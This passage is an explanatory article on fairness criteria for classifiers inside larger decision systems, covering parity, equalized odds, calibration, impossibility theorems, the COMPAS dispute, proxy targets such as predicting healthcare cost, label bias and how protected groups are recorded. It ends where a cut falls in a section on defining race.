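# Fairness criteria for a classifier inside a larger decision system

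## Fairness criteria and what they take for granted

In machine learning, a fairness criterion is a statistical condition on a model's outputs, such as equal error rates for men and women. A fairness metric measures how far a model departs from that condition. Researchers and regulators apply these criteria to the models that employers, lenders, courts and hospitals use to sort people. In the *Classification* chapter of *Fairness and Machine Learning*, Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan (2023) trace the idea to psychologists who studied educational tests in the 1960s and 1970s. Anne Cleary, who worked on the SAT, considered a test unbiased if knowing a student's group did not improve the prediction of college grades from the test score.

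A score may pass through a cutoff, a second model, a recruiter's screen and a manager's judgment before anything happens to the person it describes. The term "decision system" covers the whole chain of models, rules, staff and organisations that turn a person's data into an outcome for that person. A fairness criterion usually applies to only one part of this chain, the classifier.

### Classifiers, scores and errors

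A classifier sorts people or items into classes by predicting something nobody can observe yet, such as whether an applicant would do a job well. This unknown is the target, Y, which equals 1 or 0 for a yes-or-no question. The prediction is based on features, X, which can be observed, such as a CV or a test result. In most classifiers, a model first computes a score S, which is higher the more likely Y = 1 appears to be. A rule then compares the score with a threshold t, and the classifier's output Ŷ is 1 if S exceeds t and 0 otherwise. To build the model, developers need past cases in which somebody recorded the value of the target, also called the label.

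Comparing the output with the target gives four possible results, which analysts set out in a confusion matrix:

| | Selected (Ŷ = 1) | Rejected (Ŷ = 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified (Y = 1) | True positive | False negative |
| Unqualified (Y = 0) | False positive | True negative |

The true positive rate is the share of qualified people whom the classifier selects, and the false negative rate is the share it misses. The false positive rate is the share of unqualified people whom it selects. These three rates are calculated among people with the same true label, whereas the positive predictive value is calculated among the people selected and is the share of them who are qualified. Lowering the threshold generally raises both the true positive rate and the false positive rate, and never lowers either. The base rate p, which matters a great deal below, is the share of a group for whom Y = 1.

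The term "positive" often causes confusion in this literature because the positive outcome is not always the desirable one. In hiring, the positive class is the one people want to be in, but in criminal risk prediction it is the class of people who get arrested again, so a false positive is someone wrongly flagged as dangerous.

### The main criteria

Let A stand for a person's group, and a and b for any two groups.

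Demographic parity holds when each group receives the favourable decision at the same rate:

P(Ŷ = 1 | A = a) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = b)

Statistical parity is easy to check because its formula does not include the target. Bargh (2026), in *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds*, observes that many legal and professional frameworks have adopted it, whereas error-rate criteria need a reliable record of the truth, which is often unavailable. Omitting the target is also a weakness, because an employer could satisfy parity by choosing carefully among applicants in one group and picking at random from the other, as long as it selected both at the same rate. The recruits picked at random would then do worse on average, giving their group a bad track record.

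Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, proposed two conditions that bring the target in. Equalized odds holds when true positive rates and false positive rates are both equal across groups:

P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, A = a) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, A = b), for y = 0 and y = 1

Equal opportunity keeps only the part of equalized odds that applies when y = 1. People who merit the favourable decision must receive it at the same rate in each group, but errors on everyone else are unconstrained. A perfect classifier always satisfies both criteria, but it can violate demographic parity. The usual argument for equalizing error rates concerns who is harmed by mistakes. The usual argument against it is that when base rates differ, even the best possible predictor generally has unequal error rates, so equalizing them can make predictions worse for some people.

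Calibration concerns the score. It holds when a score means the same thing in every group, so that of people scored 0.3, about 30 percent in each group have the outcome:

P(Y = 1 | S = s, A = a) = s, for every score s and every group a

Without calibration, two people with the same score have different actual odds depending on their group, which gives whoever reads the scores a reason to treat them differently. Barocas and colleagues show that ordinary training tends to produce rough calibration if the model can detect group membership from its features, so requiring it may change very little.

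Predictive parity, a criterion for yes-or-no outputs that is closely related to calibration, requires positive predictive values to be equal across groups. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, points out that a calibrated score need not satisfy it at every threshold. Suppose everyone above the threshold scores either 0.6 or 0.9, and the scores are calibrated within each group. If one group's selected members mostly score 0.9 and the other's mostly score 0.6, a larger share of the first group's selected members will be qualified.

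Individual fairness does without groups. Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, start from a distance d(u, v) that states how different two people are for the task at hand, on a scale from 0 to 1. The classifier M gives each person a probability of each outcome, and D measures the gap between two people's probabilities. The criterion is

D(M(u), M(v)) ≤ d(u, v), for every pair of people u and v

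With a yes-or-no outcome and the simplest choice of D, two applicants at distance 0.1 may differ by at most ten percentage points in their chance of an interview. Treating everyone identically satisfies this limit, so the classifier's owner looks for the most useful rule that complies. The main difficulty is specifying d, the distance between applicants. Dwork and colleagues imagined that a regulator might impose d or a civil rights organisation might propose it, and they called justifying the assumption that such a distance is available one of the most challenging parts of their framework.

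### A worked example

Suppose two groups have 1,000 applicants each, with 500 qualified in group A and 200 in group B. A classifier selects 80 percent of the qualified and 20 percent of the unqualified applicants in both groups, so equalized odds holds.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified and selected | 400 | 160 |
| Qualified and rejected | 100 | 40 |
| Unqualified and selected | 100 | 160 |
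| Unqualified and rejected | 400 | 640 |
| Total selected | 500 | 320 |
| Selection rate | 50% | 32% |
| Qualified share of those selected | 80% | 50% |

Among the people selected, four in five from A can do the job, compared with one in two from B, so predictive parity fails badly. Demographic parity also fails, with an impact ratio of 0.64 (32 divided by 50).

The impact ratio is one group's selection rate divided by the selection rate of the group with the highest rate, and a ratio below 0.8 is customarily treated as a warning sign. This threshold comes from American employment law. The Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures established the "four-fifths rule" as a screening benchmark in 1978, and the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) reaffirmed it for algorithmic selection in 2023, according to Stanford's course chapter *Fairness in Algorithmic Decision-Making*.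 *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) reports that the rule has since become a general convention in fairness research, well beyond employment.

A ratio under 0.8 counts as evidence of adverse impact but does not settle whether the practice is unlawful. Burrows (2026), a former chair of the EEOC, writes in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* that the question under the 1964 Civil Rights Act is whether a screening device measures what the job requires. In July 2026 the National Law Review reported that the EEOC planned to rescind its interpretive portions of the guidelines, with final action projected for November and effect from January 2027, though other agencies could continue to apply them. By October the proposal was with the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact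 Guidance*.

The example also shows that an impact ratio gives little information about the classifier behind it. A perfect classifier would select exactly the 700 qualified people, with selection rates of 50 and 20 percent and an impact ratio of 0.40. The flawed classifier has a higher ratio because its false positives bring the two rates closer. An employer could raise the ratio to 0.8 by cutting selections from A to 400, without helping anyone in B.

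### Why the criteria conflict

No better tuning would have rescued the example. Suppose the employer insists on an 80 percent qualified share in both pools and keeps the true positive rate at 80 percent in both. Chouldechova derived the equation that governs this from the definitions in the confusion matrix:

FPR = p / (1 − p) × (1 − PPV) / PPV × (1 − FNR)

Here FPR is the false positive rate, FNR is the false negative rate, and PPV is the positive predictive value. The false positive rate is 20 percent for group A, as before, and must be 5 percent for group B. Unqualified applicants from A would then be four times as likely as those from B to be classified as qualified.

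Chouldechova's result follows directly. If base rates differ between two groups and a classifier has the same positive predictive value in both, then its false positive and false negative rates cannot both be equal across the groups. Equal base rates remove the conflict, and so does perfect prediction. For a yes-or-no classifier, in fact, something short of perfection is enough: if it never selects an unqualified person, the equation reads zero equals zero in every group, however many qualified people it misses. (A classifier that selects only unqualified people also slips through, to no one's benefit.)

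Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a companion theorem about scores. They set out three conditions:

- Calibration within groups.
- Balance for the positive class: people with Y = 1 have the same average score in both groups.
- Balance for the negative class: people with Y = 0 have the same average score in both groups.

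All three conditions can hold together only if the features allow perfect prediction or the two groups have equal base rates. When base rates are equal, a score can meet all three but won't necessarily do so. For example, giving everyone the base rate as their score meets all three, but it is useless because it doesn't distinguish between people.

The proof is short enough to follow with the numbers above. Calibration fixes the average score in a group: if the scores are honest at every level, they add up to the number of qualified people, so the average equals the base rate p. Let q be the average score of the qualified and n that of the unqualified. Balance means that q and n are the same in both groups, so each group has to satisfy

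(1 − p) × n + p × q = p

For group A, with p = 0.5, this reduces to n = 1 − q. For group B, with p = 0.2, it reduces to n = (1 − q) / 4. Both equations hold only when q = 1 and n = 0, which is perfect prediction, with every qualified person scoring 1 and everyone else 0. Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that a score can nearly meet the three conditions only if the data nearly fit one of the two exceptions.

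Demographic parity is also hard to combine with the other criteria. Under equalized odds, the gap between two groups' selection rates equals the true positive rate minus the false positive rate, multiplied by the difference in base rates. In the example, that is 0.6 × 0.3, or 18 percentage points, which matches the selection rates of 50% and 32%. The gap closes only if base rates are equal or the classifier selects qualified and unqualified people at the same rate, which makes it useless for telling them apart. Parity also conflicts with calibration, because each group's calibrated scores average to its base rate. *The Pokémon Theorem* (2026) extends the analysis from fixed combinations like these to every finite checklist of criteria, and recovers the older results as the checklist grows.

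In *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness*, Elzayn and Goldin (2026) calculate how much unfairness is unavoidable for any score that is calibrated over the population as a whole. They add the miscalibration between groups to the imbalance in each class, weighting the terms by how many people are affected and how far the groups overlap. The sum always equals the model's mean squared error multiplied by a measure of how unevenly the groups divide between the two outcomes. They call this product the total unfairness budget. In the worked example, if "selected" and "rejected" are treated as scores equal to the overall qualified share of each pool, the budget is about 0.15 × 0.33, or 0.05. Equalized odds makes both imbalance terms zero, so the whole budget consists of miscalibration between groups.

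The identity implies that a correction that leaves accuracy unchanged can only move unfairness from one term to another, and that a correction that reduces accuracy increases the total. A more accurate model lowers the total, but the terms can be positive or negative and may cancel, so a small total does not prove that each term is small.

### The COMPAS dispute

These theorems grew out of a dispute over COMPAS, a product of the company Northpointe that rates criminal defendants from 1 to 10 on their risk of reoffending. In May 2016 the news outlet ProPublica reported, using data from Broward County, Florida, that COMPAS was biased against Black defendants. Northpointe replied that Black and white defendants with the same rating reoffended at about the same rate.

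Both sides had calculated correctly. The Stanford chapter recomputes the figures for 5,278 defendants, counting scores of 5 and above as high risk. Among people who were not arrested again within two years, COMPAS had flagged 42.3 percent of Black defendants and 22.0 percent of white defendants. Among people who were arrested again, it had failed to flag 28.5 percent of Black defendants and 49.6 percent of white defendants. But the rearrest rates among those it flagged were close, at 65.0 percent for Black defendants and 59.5 percent for white defendants.

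Neither exception applied. The base rates were 52.3 percent for Black defendants and 39.1 percent for white defendants, and prediction was far from perfect. Raghavan (2024), in *What Should We Do when Our Ideas of Fairness Conflict?*, cites Northpointe's own analysis, in which a randomly chosen reoffender scored higher than a randomly chosen non-reoffender only about 70 percent of the time. With those base rates, equal predictive values and equal miss rates, Chouldechova's equation gives a false positive rate for Black defendants about 1.7 times the rate for white defendants. Raghavan adds that the constraint applies to human judges as much as to software, because it comes from predicting risk at all. The constraint does not excuse the particular balance of errors in COMPAS, which was still a choice. It also does not address whether a new arrest is a fair measure of a new crime.

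### What every criterion assumes

An auditor can check any of the group criteria from a table with at most three columns: each person's group, target and output. Hardt and colleagues call such tests "oblivious" because they use no other information about the model or its surroundings. Two employers could produce identical tables, one because a recruiter dislikes group B and the other because group B's applicants went to worse schools, and an auditor could not distinguish the two cases with these criteria. The auditor has to trust that the columns are accurate and take everything outside the table on trust too. Individual fairness needs neither group nor target, but it requires an agreed measure of how similar people are. In a hiring system, five assumptions matter most.

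1. The inputs are known, and they mean the same thing for everyone. A hiring model's "years of relevant experience" may really be another program's guess from the text of a CV, and a postcode may carry information about ethnicity into a model from which the developers removed ethnicity.

2. Somebody has observed each person's group. Many applicants decline to state their race or disability, so the auditor either drops them or infers the missing entry.

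3. The target is correct. An employer never learns how the rejected applicants would have performed, and for the rest it tends to record managers' ratings or past hiring decisions, which can carry the very bias under test. Demographic parity escapes this assumption, at the price described earlier.

4. There is one decision. Hiring usually involves a CV screen, a test and one or more interviews, each applied only to the survivors of the previous step, so equal rates at the screen do not settle who gets the job.

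5. The output is the outcome. Kleinberg and colleagues noted in 2016 that algorithmic estimates often serve as "input" to a larger framework that makes the decision. A recruiter may read only the top of a ranked list, or overrule it, and the applicant then experiences something the classifier never produced.

As a further part of the fifth assumption, the standard mathematics treats the population as fixed, so a prediction cannot change what it predicts. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) identifies this as a key premise of the impossibility theorems, which assume that the classifier does not affect the groups' base rates. That premise is also questionable in hiring, because people who expect a screen to reject them may stop training for the job, and people it does reject lose the experience that would have qualified them next time.

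## Proxy inputs and proxy targets

An employer who wants a hiring model to ignore ethnicity can delete the ethnicity column before training. *Beyond traditional assumptions in fair machine learning* (2021) describes this approach, called "fairness through unawareness", as the first idea that comes to mind. It is unreliable because the remaining columns, such as postcode or first name, usually carry some of the same information.

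Suppose the firm's managers used to rate members of group B too harshly, and developers train a model to predict those ratings. If the data include ethnicity, training will tend to produce a model that subtracts points for belonging to B. If the data omit ethnicity, the model will tend to subtract points for living where members of B live, because that reduces the error on the same ratings. This can happen without anyone intending it or knowing about it. Dwork and colleagues called this redundant encoding. Their examples include years of online activity, which may reveal a person's sexual preference even if no field records it.

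In *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025) tested how well a second model could predict a deleted attribute from the remaining features. They measured this by AUC, the probability that the model ranks a random member of one group and a random member of the other in the right order, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The AUC was 0.93 for gender in Adult, a standard dataset of census records, and 0.69 for ethnicity in the COMPAS data. It was highest, above 0.99, for gender in chest X-rays, which have no gender column to delete.

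A developer might also delete every feature that correlates with the sensitive attribute. *Counterfactual Reasoning for Bias Evaluation and Detection in a Fairness under Unawareness* (2023) reports an attempt to do this on the Adult data. The sensitive attribute could still be predicted, apparently from non-linear combinations of the remaining features, and all the classifiers performed worse.

That loss of accuracy can fall mainly on the group the deletion was meant to protect. In the hiring example above, 200 of group B's 1,000 applicants were qualified. Suppose 150 of those 200 hold a certificate from a college in B's part of town, as do 50 of the 800 unqualified applicants, and nobody in group A holds it. If the model has no other useful information about B's applicants, it should give certificate holders a 75 percent chance of being qualified and everyone else in B about 6 percent. An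 employer who interviews everyone above 50 percent will then interview the 200 certificate holders, 150 of whom are qualified. If a developer deletes the certificate because it identifies members of B, all 1,000 applicants from B will score 20 percent and none will get an interview, while group A's scores will stay the same.

### The dispute over leaving the attribute out

Doctors and medical researchers have argued about this at length, because many clinical formulas used to include race. According to *Clinical Algorithms and the Legacy of Race-Based Correction*, the standard formula for estimating kidney function raised the result for Black patients by about 16 percent, on the conjecture that they had more muscle mass. A higher result means healthier kidneys, so the adjustment delayed diagnoses and eligibility for transplants. Critics also object that race is a social category and that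 putting it in a formula presents it as biological. Another reason to omit race is that, under American law, a decision based explicitly on a protected attribute may count as "disparate treatment".

*Racial Bias in Clinical and Population Health Algorithms* (Coots, Linn and colleagues, 2024) defends the original kidney equations as largely accurate for both Black and non-Black patients. When hospitals dropped the adjustment and reported everyone's results as if they were white, Black patients appeared sicker than they probably were, which may have led to wrong diagnoses. Coots and colleagues also trained a diabetes model on about 18,000 people using only age and body mass index. It underestimated risk for Asian people and overestimated it for white people, so some Asian people who should have had a blood test would have missed it.

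A further calculation by Coots and colleagues weakens the case for including race, at least in this example. Adding race to the diabetes model left the screening recommendation unchanged for 94 percent of people. Those whose recommendation did change were mostly near the cutoff, where testing and not testing are about equally good. Using a deliberately simple measure of costs and benefits, they estimated the overall gain at 0.2 percent, which a small social harm from using race could outweigh. Blood tests are plentiful, though, and the result might differ for a scarce resource such as donor kidneys.

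In the kidney case, researchers avoided the choice by replacing race with cystatin C, a protein measured in blood. The new estimates are approximately calibrated without racial adjustment. Race had been a proxy for something the old formula didn't measure. The American Heart Association's newer equations for heart risk, called PREVENT, also omit race, but they include an index of social deprivation by zip code. The index helps account for risk factors that probably correlate with race, so the equations exclude race only in a narrow sense.

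### Inputs that another model produced

Many inputs are themselves estimates. A video-interview product may score a transcript from speech-recognition software, and a landlord's screening model may use a credit score. If the software makes more errors with some accents, or a short credit history gives the credit model less data, these estimates are less reliable for some people than for others.

The effect follows from a short derivation. Let T be the true quantity, with mean m and variance V. The observed score is X = T + E, where the error E averages zero, has variance N and is unrelated to T. Take an estimate of the form m + r(X − m). Its expected squared error is

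(1 − r)² × V + r² × N

which is smallest when

r = V / (V + N)

The best estimate therefore lies between the observed score and the mean, and the noisier the score, the closer the estimate is to the mean. If T and E are normally distributed, no other formula gives a more accurate estimate.

Suppose two groups have the same distribution of true ability, with mean 50 and variance 100, but one group's transcripts are noisier. An employer who knows this estimates each person's ability using the correct r for their group and selects everyone whose estimate exceeds 62.

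| | Noise variance 25 | Noise variance 100 |
|---|---|---|
| r | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Estimate for an observed score of 70 | 66 | 60 |
| Observed score needed to reach 62 | 65 | 74 |
| Share of the group selected | 9.0% | 4.5% |
| Chance of selection with a true ability of 70 | 84% | 34% |

Two people with the same observed score of 70 get different decisions. The estimates are calibrated, so people with an estimate of 62 have an average true ability of 62 in both groups. But the impact ratio is 0.50 even though the groups have equal ability, and a strong candidate from the noisier group has a much lower chance of being selected. The advantage reverses when the cutoff is below the mean. With a cutoff of 45, the employer would select 76 percent of the noisier group and 71 percent of the other.

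If the employer ignores group membership and selects everyone with an observed score above 70, it selects 7.9 percent of the noisier group and 3.7 percent of the other, because noise pushes more of the noisier group's members to extreme scores. But its members who score exactly 70 have an average true ability of 60, compared with 66 in the other group, so calibration fails. The employer can choose which of these problems to accept, but only better transcripts would remove both. This analysis assumes that errors average out to zero. If the software's mistakes systematically lower the scores of people with certain accents, the estimates also need a correction to the mean.

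Zink, Obermeyer and Pierson (2024), in *Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities*, studied a model of colorectal cancer risk that relied on patients' reported family history of the disease. The quality of those reports varied by race. Adding race to the model improved its predictions and increased the share of Black participants in the group it rated as high-risk.

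For example, suppose 10 percent of people in each of two groups have a family history of the disease, and the records capture 90 percent of these cases in one group and 50 percent in the other. Among people with no recorded history, about 1 percent of the first group and 5 percent of the second do have one. A blank entry is therefore weaker evidence of no family history in the second group, and a model without the group variable cannot directly adjust for this difference.

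Errors in an intermediate value can also harm people for reasons unrelated to any protected group. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) describes a problem that Human Rights Watch found in Universal Credit, a British welfare benefit. The system added up a claimant's income over a rolling month starting on the date of the claim. Someone who was paid their monthly £1,000 on 30 March and 29 April could appear to have earned £2,000 in one month, and lose money as a result. An auditor who took the income figure as given could have confirmed that the benefit rule treated equal incomes equally without noticing this error.

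### Predicting cost in place of need

The best-known failure of a proxy target comes from American healthcare. Health systems run high-risk care management programmes, which give patients with complex needs extra help from nurses and more primary care appointments. Because the programmes are expensive, health systems use commercial software to pick the patients. By industry estimates, such software covers about 200 million people in the United States each year. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) examined one widely used product.

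The researchers obtained the product's scores for 6,079 Black and 43,539 white primary care patients at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. The software used the previous year's insurance claims, including diagnoses, medications and costs, but excluded race. Its target was the patient's total medical cost in the following year. The hospital automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile of the score for the programme and referred those above the 55th to their doctors for consideration.

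Obermeyer and colleagues compared the scores with the patients' health records. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had 4.8 active chronic conditions on average and white patients had 3.8. Black patients also had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia than white patients with the same score. To estimate the effect on enrolment, the researchers simulated swaps at the cutoff, replacing healthier white patients just above it with sicker Black patients just below it until the two were equally ill. The swaps raised the Black share of selected patients from 17.7 to 46.5 percent.

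The score was, however, well calibrated as a prediction of cost. Among patients with scores in the top 5 percent, Black patients later cost $35,541 on average and white patients $34,059. But Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions, so an accurate prediction of cost had to understate Black patients' needs. All the patients had insurance, but Obermeyer and colleagues point to other barriers, such as transport, childcare and jobs, as well as lower trust in the health system and differences in how doctors treat Black patients.

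The researchers then trained three new models on the hospital's data, again without race, changing only the target. The table describes the patients each model placed at or above the 97th percentile.

| Target | Black share of the group | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
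| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

All three models predicted reasonably well by the usual measures, and a developer could have defended any of them. But the Black share of the selected group nearly doubled from the first model to the last. These figures are probably a better guide to what changing the target can achieve than the simulated 46.5 percent, which assumes that the remaining gap in health at the cutoff disappears. Doctors, who had the final say on enrolment, corrected little of the bias. The patients who actually enrolled were 19.2 percent Black, compared with 18.3 percent if the hospital had enrolled patients at random within each band of scores.

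The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million of its own patients and confirmed the result. At equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions in total than white patients. When the manufacturer and the researchers tried a target that combined health with cost, the excess fell by 84 percent, to 7,758. They planned to build improvements into a future version.

The study also affected policy. *Awareness of Racial and Ethnic Bias and Potential Solutions to Address Bias* recounts that Congress asked a federal agency in 2020 to review the use of race and ethnicity in healthcare algorithms. The review, *Impact of Healthcare Algorithms on Racial and Ethnic Disparities in Health*, found 58 relevant studies among 11,500 citations, 41 of which dealt only with ways of reducing bias or disparities. *Guiding principles to address the impact of algorithm bias* defines an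 unbiased algorithm as one for which patients with the same score have the same basic needs, which is close to the test Obermeyer and colleagues applied. Some developers have also changed their targets. The PREVENT equations include heart failure, which is more common among Black Americans and was left out of older heart-risk scores.

### Passing every test against the wrong target

The cost score was only roughly calibrated, but a classifier can satisfy a criterion exactly and still fail the people it is meant for. For example, two groups of 1,000 patients might each include 200 people who need extra care. In group A, all 200 have high costs. In group B, only 100 do, because the other 100 can't get appointments. Developers use "high cost" as the label and build a classifier that predicts it perfectly.

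The classifier predicts the recorded label without error, so equalized odds, equal opportunity and predictive parity all hold exactly for that label. When need is the target instead, the true positive rate is 100 percent in A and 50 percent in B.

A repair would also look worse in an audit based on the recorded label. If the hospital found the other 100 patients in B and enrolled them, the auditor would record 100 false positives among B's 900 "low-cost" patients, a false positive rate of 11 percent compared with zero in A. The original classifier does violate demographic parity, since it selects 20 percent of A and 10 percent of B, but the same selection rates would violate it if group B were simply healthier.

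Jacobs and Wallach describe this kind of failure in social scientists' terms for measurement. Need is a "construct", something nobody can observe directly. Cost is an "operationalisation" of need, a measurable stand-in that relies on an assumption about how the two are related. Construct validity is the extent to which the stand-in captures the construct, and Jacobs and Wallach divide it into several parts that developers can examine separately.

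As a measure of health, cost has face validity, meaning that the results look plausible, because sicker people generally cost more. It lacks content validity because it also reflects access to care. Discriminant validity concerns whether a measure has picked up something it shouldn't. The warning sign here was that Black patients made up only 18 percent of those selected, when known health disparities would suggest a higher figure. Predictive validity concerns whether a measure predicts related things that were not part of it, and patients with equal predicted costs had unequal health.

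A developer could have run the last two checks before release. Comparing two tools is less informative if they share a flaw. For example, COMPAS scores would probably agree with those of any other tool that uses arrests as a proxy for crimes, and that agreement would be falsely reassuring.

### Biased labels and the choice of inputs

Label bias is a systematic error in the recorded target, as when police arrest people for the same offence at different rates in different neighbourhoods. To test its effect, Ceccon and colleagues switched a share of the disadvantaged group's positive labels to negative in the training data, trained ordinary models and tested them on unaltered data. In the Adult dataset, switching 20 percent of women's high-income labels widened the gap in true positive rates between men and women from 8 to 21 percentage points, and switching all of them widened it to 55. In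 the COMPAS data and in Folktables, an employment dataset, even switching all of the disadvantaged group's positive labels produced no statistically significant change in the gap.

COMPAS and Folktables were also the datasets with the weakest proxies. A model can reproduce the false labels for the disadvantaged group alone only when the features reveal who belongs to which group. Otherwise, the false labels also affect predictions for the advantaged group. In Folktables, the advantaged group's true positive rate fell too, so the gap stayed small partly because the model got worse for everyone. Ceccon and colleagues found that removing the features most correlated with the protected attribute reduced the effect of the switched labels, especially in Adult, where the proxies were strong. Deleting proxies is most justified in this situation, but developers outside an experiment may not recognize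 it because they rarely have clean labels to test on.

The same experiments cast doubt on the common remedy of collecting more data about the disadvantaged group. Leaving the group out of the training data made little difference to the gap in most datasets. When a fifth of the positive labels were switched, the gap was smaller without the group in six of eight comparisons, though mostly by less than the variation between runs.

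When labels are biased, a model can predict behaviour more accurately with less information. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2023), in *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink*, consider two people with identical arrest records, one of whom lives in a heavily policed neighbourhood. It takes fewer offences to build up the same record there, so that person has probably offended less and, if neighbourhood has little effect on behaviour, is less likely to offend in future. But that person is also more likely to be arrested again, so a model that predicts arrests will use the neighbourhood to raise their risk score, even though the evidence about behaviour suggests a lower one.

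Their general result has a short proof. Let δ be the adjustment that an extra feature makes to a prediction based on the other features X. Because δ averages zero for any given X, including the feature changes the expected squared error, measured against the true outcome Y, by

E[δ²] − 2 × E[Cov(δ, Y | X)]

The first term is never negative, so if the adjustment and the true outcome are negatively correlated among people with the same X, the second term adds to the error and the model does better without the feature. In the simplest (linear) case, this happens when the feature's correlations with the recorded label and with the true outcome, given the other features, have opposite signs. If the label differs from the truth only by independent random noise, the usual advice to include more information generally holds.

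A developer can calculate an input's correlation with the recorded label but usually not with the true outcome. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues faced this problem when they applied their result to 25,918 felony arrest cases from an American county. The records contained later arrests but not later crimes, so they had to simulate the crimes under different assumptions, and whether to include neighbourhood depended on the assumption. Deciding which inputs to include therefore requires some theory of how policing leads to arrests.

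### Outcomes that nobody observes

Sometimes the earlier decision determines who has a label at all. A bank learns whether people repay only if it lends to them, and a welfare office finds fraud only in the cases it investigates. Researchers call these selective labels.

Suppose a bank receives 1,000 loan applications from each of two groups, A and B, and approves 500 from each, and 450 of the approved borrowers in each group repay. The bank can verify that predictive values are equal at 90 percent, but it can't verify equal opportunity, which depends on how many of the rejected applicants would have repaid. In each group, the true positive rate is 100 percent if none of the 500 rejected applicants would have repaid, and 47 percent (450 out of 950) if all of them would have. If the bank held group B to a stricter standard, B's rejected applicants would include more people who would have repaid,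 but the repayment records wouldn't show it. A model trained on those records would also lack outcomes for the rejected applicants.

Coots and colleagues describe how the American Heart Association's heart failure score, which predicts the risk of dying in hospital, may have a similar problem. Its developers used data on patients already admitted with heart failure. Black patients in these data died less often, contrary to expectations. A possible explanation is that Black patients had less access to cardiology care, so those who reached the hospital's cardiologists were unusually well connected to the health system and at lower risk. Coots and colleagues warn that the score might underestimate the risk for Black patients at hospitals that serve poorer communities.

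A bank can fill in some of the missing labels by approving a small random sample of the applicants it would normally reject. It loses money when these applicants default, but it learns something about the error rates that it could not learn from its existing records. This method is hardly an option for a court, which would have to release defendants at random.

### Estimating a labeller's threshold

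Many models use labels that people supply by hand. *Fairness On The Ground* (Bakalar, Barreto and colleagues, 2021) presents a method that Facebook researchers developed for checking such labels for bias. Its example is an online platform where reviewers decide whether posts break the rules against bullying. The platform uses those decisions to remove posts and to train the software that detects bullying. An expert in the written policy also judges a sample of the posts, and the method treats the expert's judgments as correct.

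The method estimates the implied threshold, which is the probability of a violation at which reviewers switch from leaving a post up to taking it down. Comparing reviewers' error rates across groups would be simple but misleading. Most posts are obviously harmless (such as "Happy birthday!"), and a group that writes more of them will have a lower false positive rate however strictly reviewers treat its borderline posts.

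It relies on signal detection theory, which psychologists developed in the 1940s and 1950s and have applied to tasks such as reading radar. The theory assumes that each post gives the reviewer an overall impression of how bad it is, called the signal, and that the reviewer removes the post if the signal exceeds some level t. Signals from harmless posts follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. Those from violating posts follow one with the same variance and a higher mean, d′, which measures how easily reviewers can tell the two kinds apart. With Φ as the cumulative normal distribution,

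FPR = 1 − Φ(t) and FNR = Φ(t − d′)

The two observed error rates therefore determine t and d′. If φ is the share of posts that break the rules, Bayes' rule then gives

implied threshold = 1 / (1 + (1 − φ)/φ × exp(d′²/2 − t × d′))

Suppose reviewers wrongly remove 5 percent of harmless posts and miss 20 percent of violating ones in both group A and group B. An audit of error rates would find no difference. These rates give a t of 1.64 and a d′ of 2.49. If 20 percent of A's posts and 10 percent of B's break the rules, the implied threshold is 40 percent for A and 23 percent for B, so reviewers are taking down B's posts on considerably weaker evidence.

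The method depends on its assumptions about the signal. Bakalar and colleagues note that it gives wrong estimates when posts fall into three clusters, such as clearly harmless, clearly abusive and truly ambiguous. A low d′ is also hard to interpret, because reviewers may be struggling with difficult posts or rushing through posts from people they care less about. Above all, the method needs an expert whose answers can be treated as correct. An expert can judge whether reviewers apply a written policy correctly, but no expert can tell from a list of arrests which crimes the police missed. Bakalar and colleagues also leave aside whether the label is the right thing to measure, so reviewers who perfectly apply a bad definition of bullying to every group will pass the test.

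## Protected groups that are hard to define or observe

Every group criterion requires a record of who belongs to which group, and in the examples so far that record was given. An employer who has to make one must decide what a category such as "Black" or "female" refers to, find out who belongs to it when applicants haven't said, and choose which categories, or combinations of them, to compare.

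### What the record refers to

Both sides in the COMPAS dispute relied on the race that the Broward County Sheriff's Office had recorded for each defendant. *Towards a Critical Race Methodology in Algorithmic Fairness* (Hanna, Denton and colleagues, 2019) reports that one of the ProPublica journalists did not know how the county had classified people. An officer might have judged by appearance, asked the defendant or copied an older record. Methods vary between police forces, and the same person's race can differ from one record to the next.

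"Race" can mean several things, which researchers measure in different ways. Hanna and colleagues adapt a scheme by the sociologist Wendy Roth that matches each measure to the questions it suits.

| Measure | How researchers obtain it | Suitable questions |
|---|---|---|
| Racial identity | An open question | Voting, social networks |
| Self-classification | Boxes on a form | Population and disease statistics |
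| Observed race | Another person's judgment | Discrimination, policing, segregation |
| Reflected race | Asking what race most people take you for | Perceived discrimination |
| Physical appearance | Skin colour, hair, facial features | Discrimination, income gaps |

Ancestry and legal status are distinct from how a person looks or what they write on a form. For example, membership of a Native American tribe can depend on "blood quantum", a required fraction of tribal descent.

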